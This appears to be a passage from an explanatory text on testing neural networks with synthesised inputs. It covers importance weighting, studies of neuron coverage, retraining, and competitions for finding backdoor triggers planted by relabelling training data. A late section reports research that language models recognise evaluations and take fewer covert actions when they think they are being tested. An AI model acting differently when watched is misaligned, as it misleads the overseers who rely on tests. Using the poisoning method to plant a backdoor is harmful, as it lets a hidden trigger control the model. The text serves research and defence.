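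$$\int f(\mathbf{x})\,p(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x} = \int f(\mathbf{x})\,\frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\,q(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\frac{p(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)}$$

Statisticians call this importance sampling. The weight $p/q$ is below 1 for inputs that are more common in the test than in use.

The same calculation works for groups of inputs. Suppose half of the synthesised 4s have an unusual flourish, but only 1% of deployment inputs do.

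| Kind of input | Share of test | Share of deployment | Weight | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 99% | 1.98 | 2% |
| With the flourish | 50% | 1% | 0.02 | 80% |

The network fails on 41% of the test inputs. After weighting them to match deployment, the estimated failure rate is 0.5 × 0.02 × 1.98 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0278, or about 2.8%. Inputs with the flourish account for 0.8 percentage points of this, which is 80% of 1%. If only one deployment input in a million had the flourish, such inputs would add at most one error per million.

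The estimate of 0.8 points assumes that the network fails as often on real flourishes as on synthesised ones. This is often too pessimistic, because the search selects the versions that most strongly activate suspicious neurons. If the network misread only 5% of real 4s with the flourish, they would add 0.05 points. Weighting whole groups can't correct for this difference, and testers can rarely calculate the weights for individual inputs that could.

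Nobody knows $p$ for a particular image, so the tester has to estimate it with a model, and small details can change the estimate enormously. In the earlier variational autoencoder example, faint changes to the background lowered the log score by 5,000, which would shrink the weight by a factor of $e^{5000}$.

The density $q$ is also hard to obtain. Gradient ascent moves each seed through many steps, so the density of the results depends on how the search stretches or squeezes the space between seeds. With a fixed set of seeds and no randomness, the search can produce only one input per seed, so $q$ isn't a density.

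Even with both densities, the formula misses failures in regions that the search never reaches. Suppose 5% of the mail is in a regional style that no synthesised input resembles. The sum contains no term for that style, so it could miss up to five percentage points of failures. The weights should average about 1, but here they would average about 0.95, so the tester could tell that something was missing.

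A few large weights can also make the estimate useless. Suppose 999 synthesised inputs have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 500. The average weight is almost exactly 1, but whether that one input fails changes the estimated failure rate by 50 percentage points.

It is usually more practical to use synthesised failures to identify a suspicious feature, then count how often it appears in field records and test the network on real examples. This requires neither density. For example, if none of 30,000 recent scans contains the flourish, it probably adds at most about 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate.

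### Does higher neuron coverage produce better tests?

Without field records, a tester might hope that activating more neurons would at least produce more useful failures. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examined this with 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, using eight networks that classify handwritten digits, classify CIFAR-10 photographs or steer a car.

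They altered the images with two standard adversarial attacks and added a term to each attack's objective to increase neuron coverage. The term penalises uneven activity within a layer, which tends to activate inactive neurons. They varied its weight from 0 to 100,000. They rescaled activations to between 0 and 1 and measured coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75.

They then correlated coverage with three properties of the test suites. Defect detection was the share of altered images on which the attack succeeded. Naturalness was the inception score or FID. Impartiality was how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the possible outputs. They considered a correlation of at least 0.7 strong.

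| Property | Comparisons | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 64 | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 64 | 1 | 44 |
| Impartiality | 64 | 3 | 21 |

These results are good evidence against using coverage as the sole aim of a search. The paper's claim that higher coverage leads to fewer defects is less well supported, because most of the correlations with defect detection were weak and their averages at the different thresholds were mostly close to zero. The extra term also competes with the attack, whose average success rate fell from 65% to 35% as the term's weight increased from 0 to 100,000. Some of the harm may therefore come from this conflict.

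The evidence is clearer on naturalness, which tended to fall as coverage rose. FID, which is higher for less natural images, rose with coverage in 24 of 32 comparisons. Between two of the suites, coverage increased from 29% to 33% while FID rose from 0.10 to 2.96. However, both measures of naturalness have the weaknesses described earlier, and nobody checked these images against field records.

An experiment with digits suggests why increasing coverage can bias a network's predictions. The researchers started with 300 images, 30 of each digit, and increased coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the resulting images as 8s. Images of an 8 already activated more neurons than those of most other digits, so the search could increase coverage by making other digits more like 8s.

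Counting neurons one at a time also ignores which ones are active together. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, one image of a vehicle beside a stop sign covers both. A test suite could therefore reach full coverage without including an image of a stop sign on an empty road.

An earlier paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), suggests that coverage-guided tools find failures mainly because they search for adversarial examples. Its preliminary experiments found adversarial examples throughout the regions that coverage measures define, while natural examples were sparse. This explanation is consistent with the random controls described earlier, in which exciting arbitrary neurons also caused many errors.

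### Replies and later evidence

Some researchers replied that the problem was how testers measured coverage. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed NLC, which replaces the count of active neurons with a measure of how much neurons' activations vary and how they vary together. In their experiments, NLC performed better than existing measures.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower NLC. If two tests give a neuron values of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with values of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

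They also argue that a test suite's coverage is different from its ability to reveal faults. A suite of only rare failures may find many errors but cover little of the network's ordinary behaviour. According to their review, researchers have mostly evaluated coverage with adversarial examples and have done little to test whether it helps find ordinary mistakes.

Results for language models are similar. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several coverage measures on five transformer models, the type of network behind current language models. Inputs that caused errors increased coverage by only 0.32% more than noisy inputs did. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the inputs being new, whether or not the model gets them wrong.

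Coverage was more useful for measuring variety. It tracked the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and how well they represented different categories in 30. Using it to guide generation also produced slightly more adversarial examples. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 4.56% and its introduction as 3.35%, but either figure is small given the overhead of monitoring so many neurons.

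*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the evidence on coverage as generally discouraging. Coverage can help a tester notice that a test suite is repetitive, but it doesn't show how often any of the inputs will occur in deployment.

### Retraining on the failures

If synthesised failures expose weaknesses that matter in use, training the network on them should improve its accuracy on new natural data. Pei and colleagues provided some evidence of this, reporting that retraining on images from DeepXplore improved accuracy by up to 3%. But many later studies mainly measured accuracy on adversarial examples.

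In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues criticise the field for assuming, without careful checks, that retraining helps. Their tool alternates between generating difficult inputs and retraining the network. After each round, it attacks a separate set of images and measures the network's accuracy on the altered versions. It stops when this accuracy reaches a chosen level or the testing budget runs out.

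Wang and colleagues report a 67.02% increase in this kind of robustness. Their procedure allows some loss of accuracy on normal data, so the result does not show that the retrained networks would make fewer errors in ordinary use.

Guo and colleagues retrained networks on inputs that SUNTest had created by exciting suspicious neurons. They report average accuracy gains up to 8.04% larger than those from other generators. They used adversarial attacks to create varied data for the evaluation, so this figure doesn't measure the effect on natural images alone.

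A network retrained on one kind of synthesised input may improve on that kind and still fail on another. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that training on examples from gradient-based attacks did not repair failures detected by coverage-driven tools, even when those tools were restricted to the kinds of change that gradient-based attacks can make.

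Retraining can even make a network worse in deployment. Suppose it raises accuracy on a rare style of digit from 20% to 90% but lowers it on all other digits from 98% to 97.5%. The table shows how overall accuracy depends on how often the rare style appears.

| Share of deployment with the rare style | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.1% | 97.9% | 97.5% |

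The network improves overall only if the style makes up more than about 0.7% of the mail. Retraining also teaches the network a mistake if an input is labelled incorrectly, as when the search turns a 4 into a legible 9 and the tester adds it to the training data as a 4.

A fair experiment would compare three versions of the network: one trained further on synthesised inputs, one on the same number of additional real inputs, and one on the original data for the same length of time. The researchers would then test all three on recent field data not used in the search or the training. If the first version did no better than the third, the synthesised inputs would not have improved accuracy on ordinary inputs, though they might still have made the network harder to attack.

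### When unrealistic inputs are useful

The best reason to use unrealistic inputs is that testing on existing data can't show how a network responds to a feature missing from that data. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) make this argument for synthesised features in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, though they accept that these are not real inputs.

A failure on a synthesised input matters more when a system faces attackers, because they choose their own inputs. A trigger that appears once in ten million ordinary images can appear in every image an attacker submits, so its rarity in past deployment doesn't limit the number of failures. The tester has to judge whether an attacker could discover the trigger and deliver it. Someone who uploads image files can control individual pixels, while someone standing in front of a camera may need a pattern that still works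 after printing, at different angles and in different lighting.

Rare failures can also matter when nobody is attacking the system. A problem that affects one image in a million could cause 1,000 errors a day in a service that classifies a billion images a day. For a system whose errors can kill people, even one failure a year may be unacceptable. We still need to estimate how often such failures would occur, but a low frequency alone doesn't make them acceptable.

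Altered images can reveal faults even when the original network classifies them correctly. Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network by injecting artificial faults. Ordinary test images detected 44 of these, and images with adversarial changes that left the original network's predictions unchanged detected 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images were better, but they were at least about as useful for detecting these faults.

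### Finding triggers that researchers planted

Casper and colleagues tested whether synthesised images help people find hidden faults. They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, each of which made the network favour a particular wrong class. Because they knew the triggers, they could check whether an explanation was correct.

| Type of trigger | Triggers | How often they worked |
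|---|---|---|
| Patch added to the image | Smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92% to 98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82% to 100% |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31% to 43% |

To plant a patch or style, the researchers altered and relabelled one training image in 3,000. For an object such as a fork, they relabelled about one in 1,500 photographs without changing the pixels. They then trained the network for two more passes through the data, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

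Nine methods were used to synthesise images for each target class. Some maximised an output or inner neuron, while others produced a patch that caused the wrong classification when added to many different photographs. Of the 1,000 participants, a different group of 100 saw the images from each method, and the remaining 100 saw all the images together. For every trigger, participants chose from eight answers, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

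With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time on average. The most successful methods used adversarial patches made with an image generator, or natural patches selected using those adversarial patches. Combining all the methods did slightly better than any one method, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method was successful for triggers based on style.

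Images that maximised inner neurons were less helpful than images that maximised the target class directly. To choose the inner neurons, the researchers ran ordinary validation images through the network and doubled the activation of each neuron in the last hidden layer, one at a time. They visualised the ten neurons whose doubling raised the target class's score most.

They suggest that several neurons together usually represent a trigger, and that individual neurons also respond to many irrelevant features. This is a reason to study groups of neurons, but the experiment didn't test pathways. The selection method may also have contributed to the poor result. Doubling an activation of zero changes nothing, so the method could overlook a neuron that is active only when the trigger is present.

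SNAFUE, one of the new methods, uses synthesised images to find real ones. It creates adversarial patches with a generator, then searches natural images for those that produce the activations in the network most similar to the patches' activations. It then tests which of these images cause the wrong classification when pasted into other photographs. The pasted combination may still be unrealistic, but each part is a natural image that people can recognise. A tester could then look for the same object in ordinary scenes.

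The task was easier than finding an unknown fault, because the researchers knew which class each trigger produced and participants only had to recognise the trigger in a short list. Casper and colleagues also warn that planted triggers tend to be strongly associated with the network's response, so real faults may be harder to find. A method that finds a fork in this test can expose one kind of planted association, but it may be much less successful with mistakes that arise during normal training.

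### Newer tests with planted faults

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition that included four secret triggers in the same network: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Each trigger worked on only 18% to 40% of images. Two of the five entries identified all four triggers, two identified three, and SNAFUE identified only the spoon.

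Prototype Generation, one of the entries that found three, adjusts pixels to activate a class's output neuron and uses only a weak natural prior. Its developers found that when they only maximised the neuron's value, ordinary features of the class tended to obscure the trigger. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity and favoured images that differed from one another, but ordinary features still dominated some results.

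Both entries with a perfect score compared the altered network with a clean one. A buyer of a suspicious network may not have a clean copy, so these methods could perform worse in practice. One of the two, TextCAVs, doesn't synthesise images. It measures how sensitive each network is to a list of concepts and looks for concepts that affect only the altered network. The other entry, which generates patches, also set a record for helping people identify the original 12 triggers. Style triggers remained difficult to identify.

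*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, which the European Space Agency ran with models that forecast spacecraft measurements. The organisers released one clean model and 45 altered versions. When a hidden pattern appeared in the recent measurements, an altered model repeated it in its forecast. The 217 teams had to reconstruct the patterns, each with three channels of 75 values. Some patterns appeared in only one channel.

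The score was the average error as a fraction of the pattern's range, with each value's error capped at 1. Submitting only zeros gave an error of 0.173. The organisers' gradient-based search reduced this to 0.150, and the winning team reached 0.044.

The winner first tried 35 simple shapes, including steps and waves, on the assumption that a person had designed the patterns. After adjusting the best candidates, partly by gradient descent, the winning program repeatedly applied

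$$\boldsymbol{\delta} \leftarrow f(\mathbf{X} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) - f(\mathbf{X})$$

Here **X** is a series of normal measurements, $f$ is the altered model's forecast, and **δ** is the candidate pattern. The right-hand side is the part of the forecast that the candidate causes. If the candidate is correct, the model repeats it and the update leaves it almost unchanged. If the candidate is only close to the correct pattern, repeated updates may bring it closer.

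The useful prior in this search described what an attacker would plant rather than what a sensor would normally record, and it would be less helpful against an attacker who chose a complicated pattern. The teams also had a clean model and clean data, and knew the pattern's length and how the altered models responded to it. Text searches have faced harder conditions in this respect. In *ContextBench*, optimising a model's output rarely found its secret password.

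### Language models that recognise tests

A test can also misrepresent deployment because a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use in 1,000 examples. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that this awareness affects behaviour, with models taking fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being tested. A low failure rate in a test may therefore underestimate the rate in use. This evidence comes from written scenarios and records of tasks, not from inputs made by gradient ascent, so it does not show that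 models recognise synthesised prompts as tests or respond to them differently.

### What a test report should state

A reader can judge how far a synthesised failure applies only if the report describes both the search and the evidence from the field. For a network that reads digits on mail, the main entries might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | The network misreads some legible 4s with a very long crossbar |
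| Targets and seeds | Ten suspicious neurons per layer; 1,000 correctly classified 4s |
| Permitted changes | A drawing model moves each control point by up to two pixels |
| Failures, with a control | 600 failures with suspicious neurons; 420 with the same number of random neurons |
| Label checks | People confirmed the label of 150 of 200 randomly chosen failures |
| Frequency in the field | 12 examples of the long crossbar in 30,000 randomly chosen scans |
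| Failures on real examples | The network misread 3 of the 12 |
| Gaps | All scans came from one country and one type of scanner |

The test failure rate is 60%, but the label checks suggest that only about 450 of the 600 failures are real errors. The control suggests that many of them don't depend on the suspicious neurons. In the field sample, the network misread a long crossbar in 3 of 30,000 scans, or 10 per 100,000. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2 to 29 per 100,000.

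The report should also give the date of the scans, the version of the network and the number of searches the tester ran before choosing the published settings. If the claim concerns an attacker, the report should state what the attacker must know and control. For example, a trigger that requires exact pixel values may be a serious problem for a website that accepts image files, but only a minor one for a post office that scans paper envelopes.
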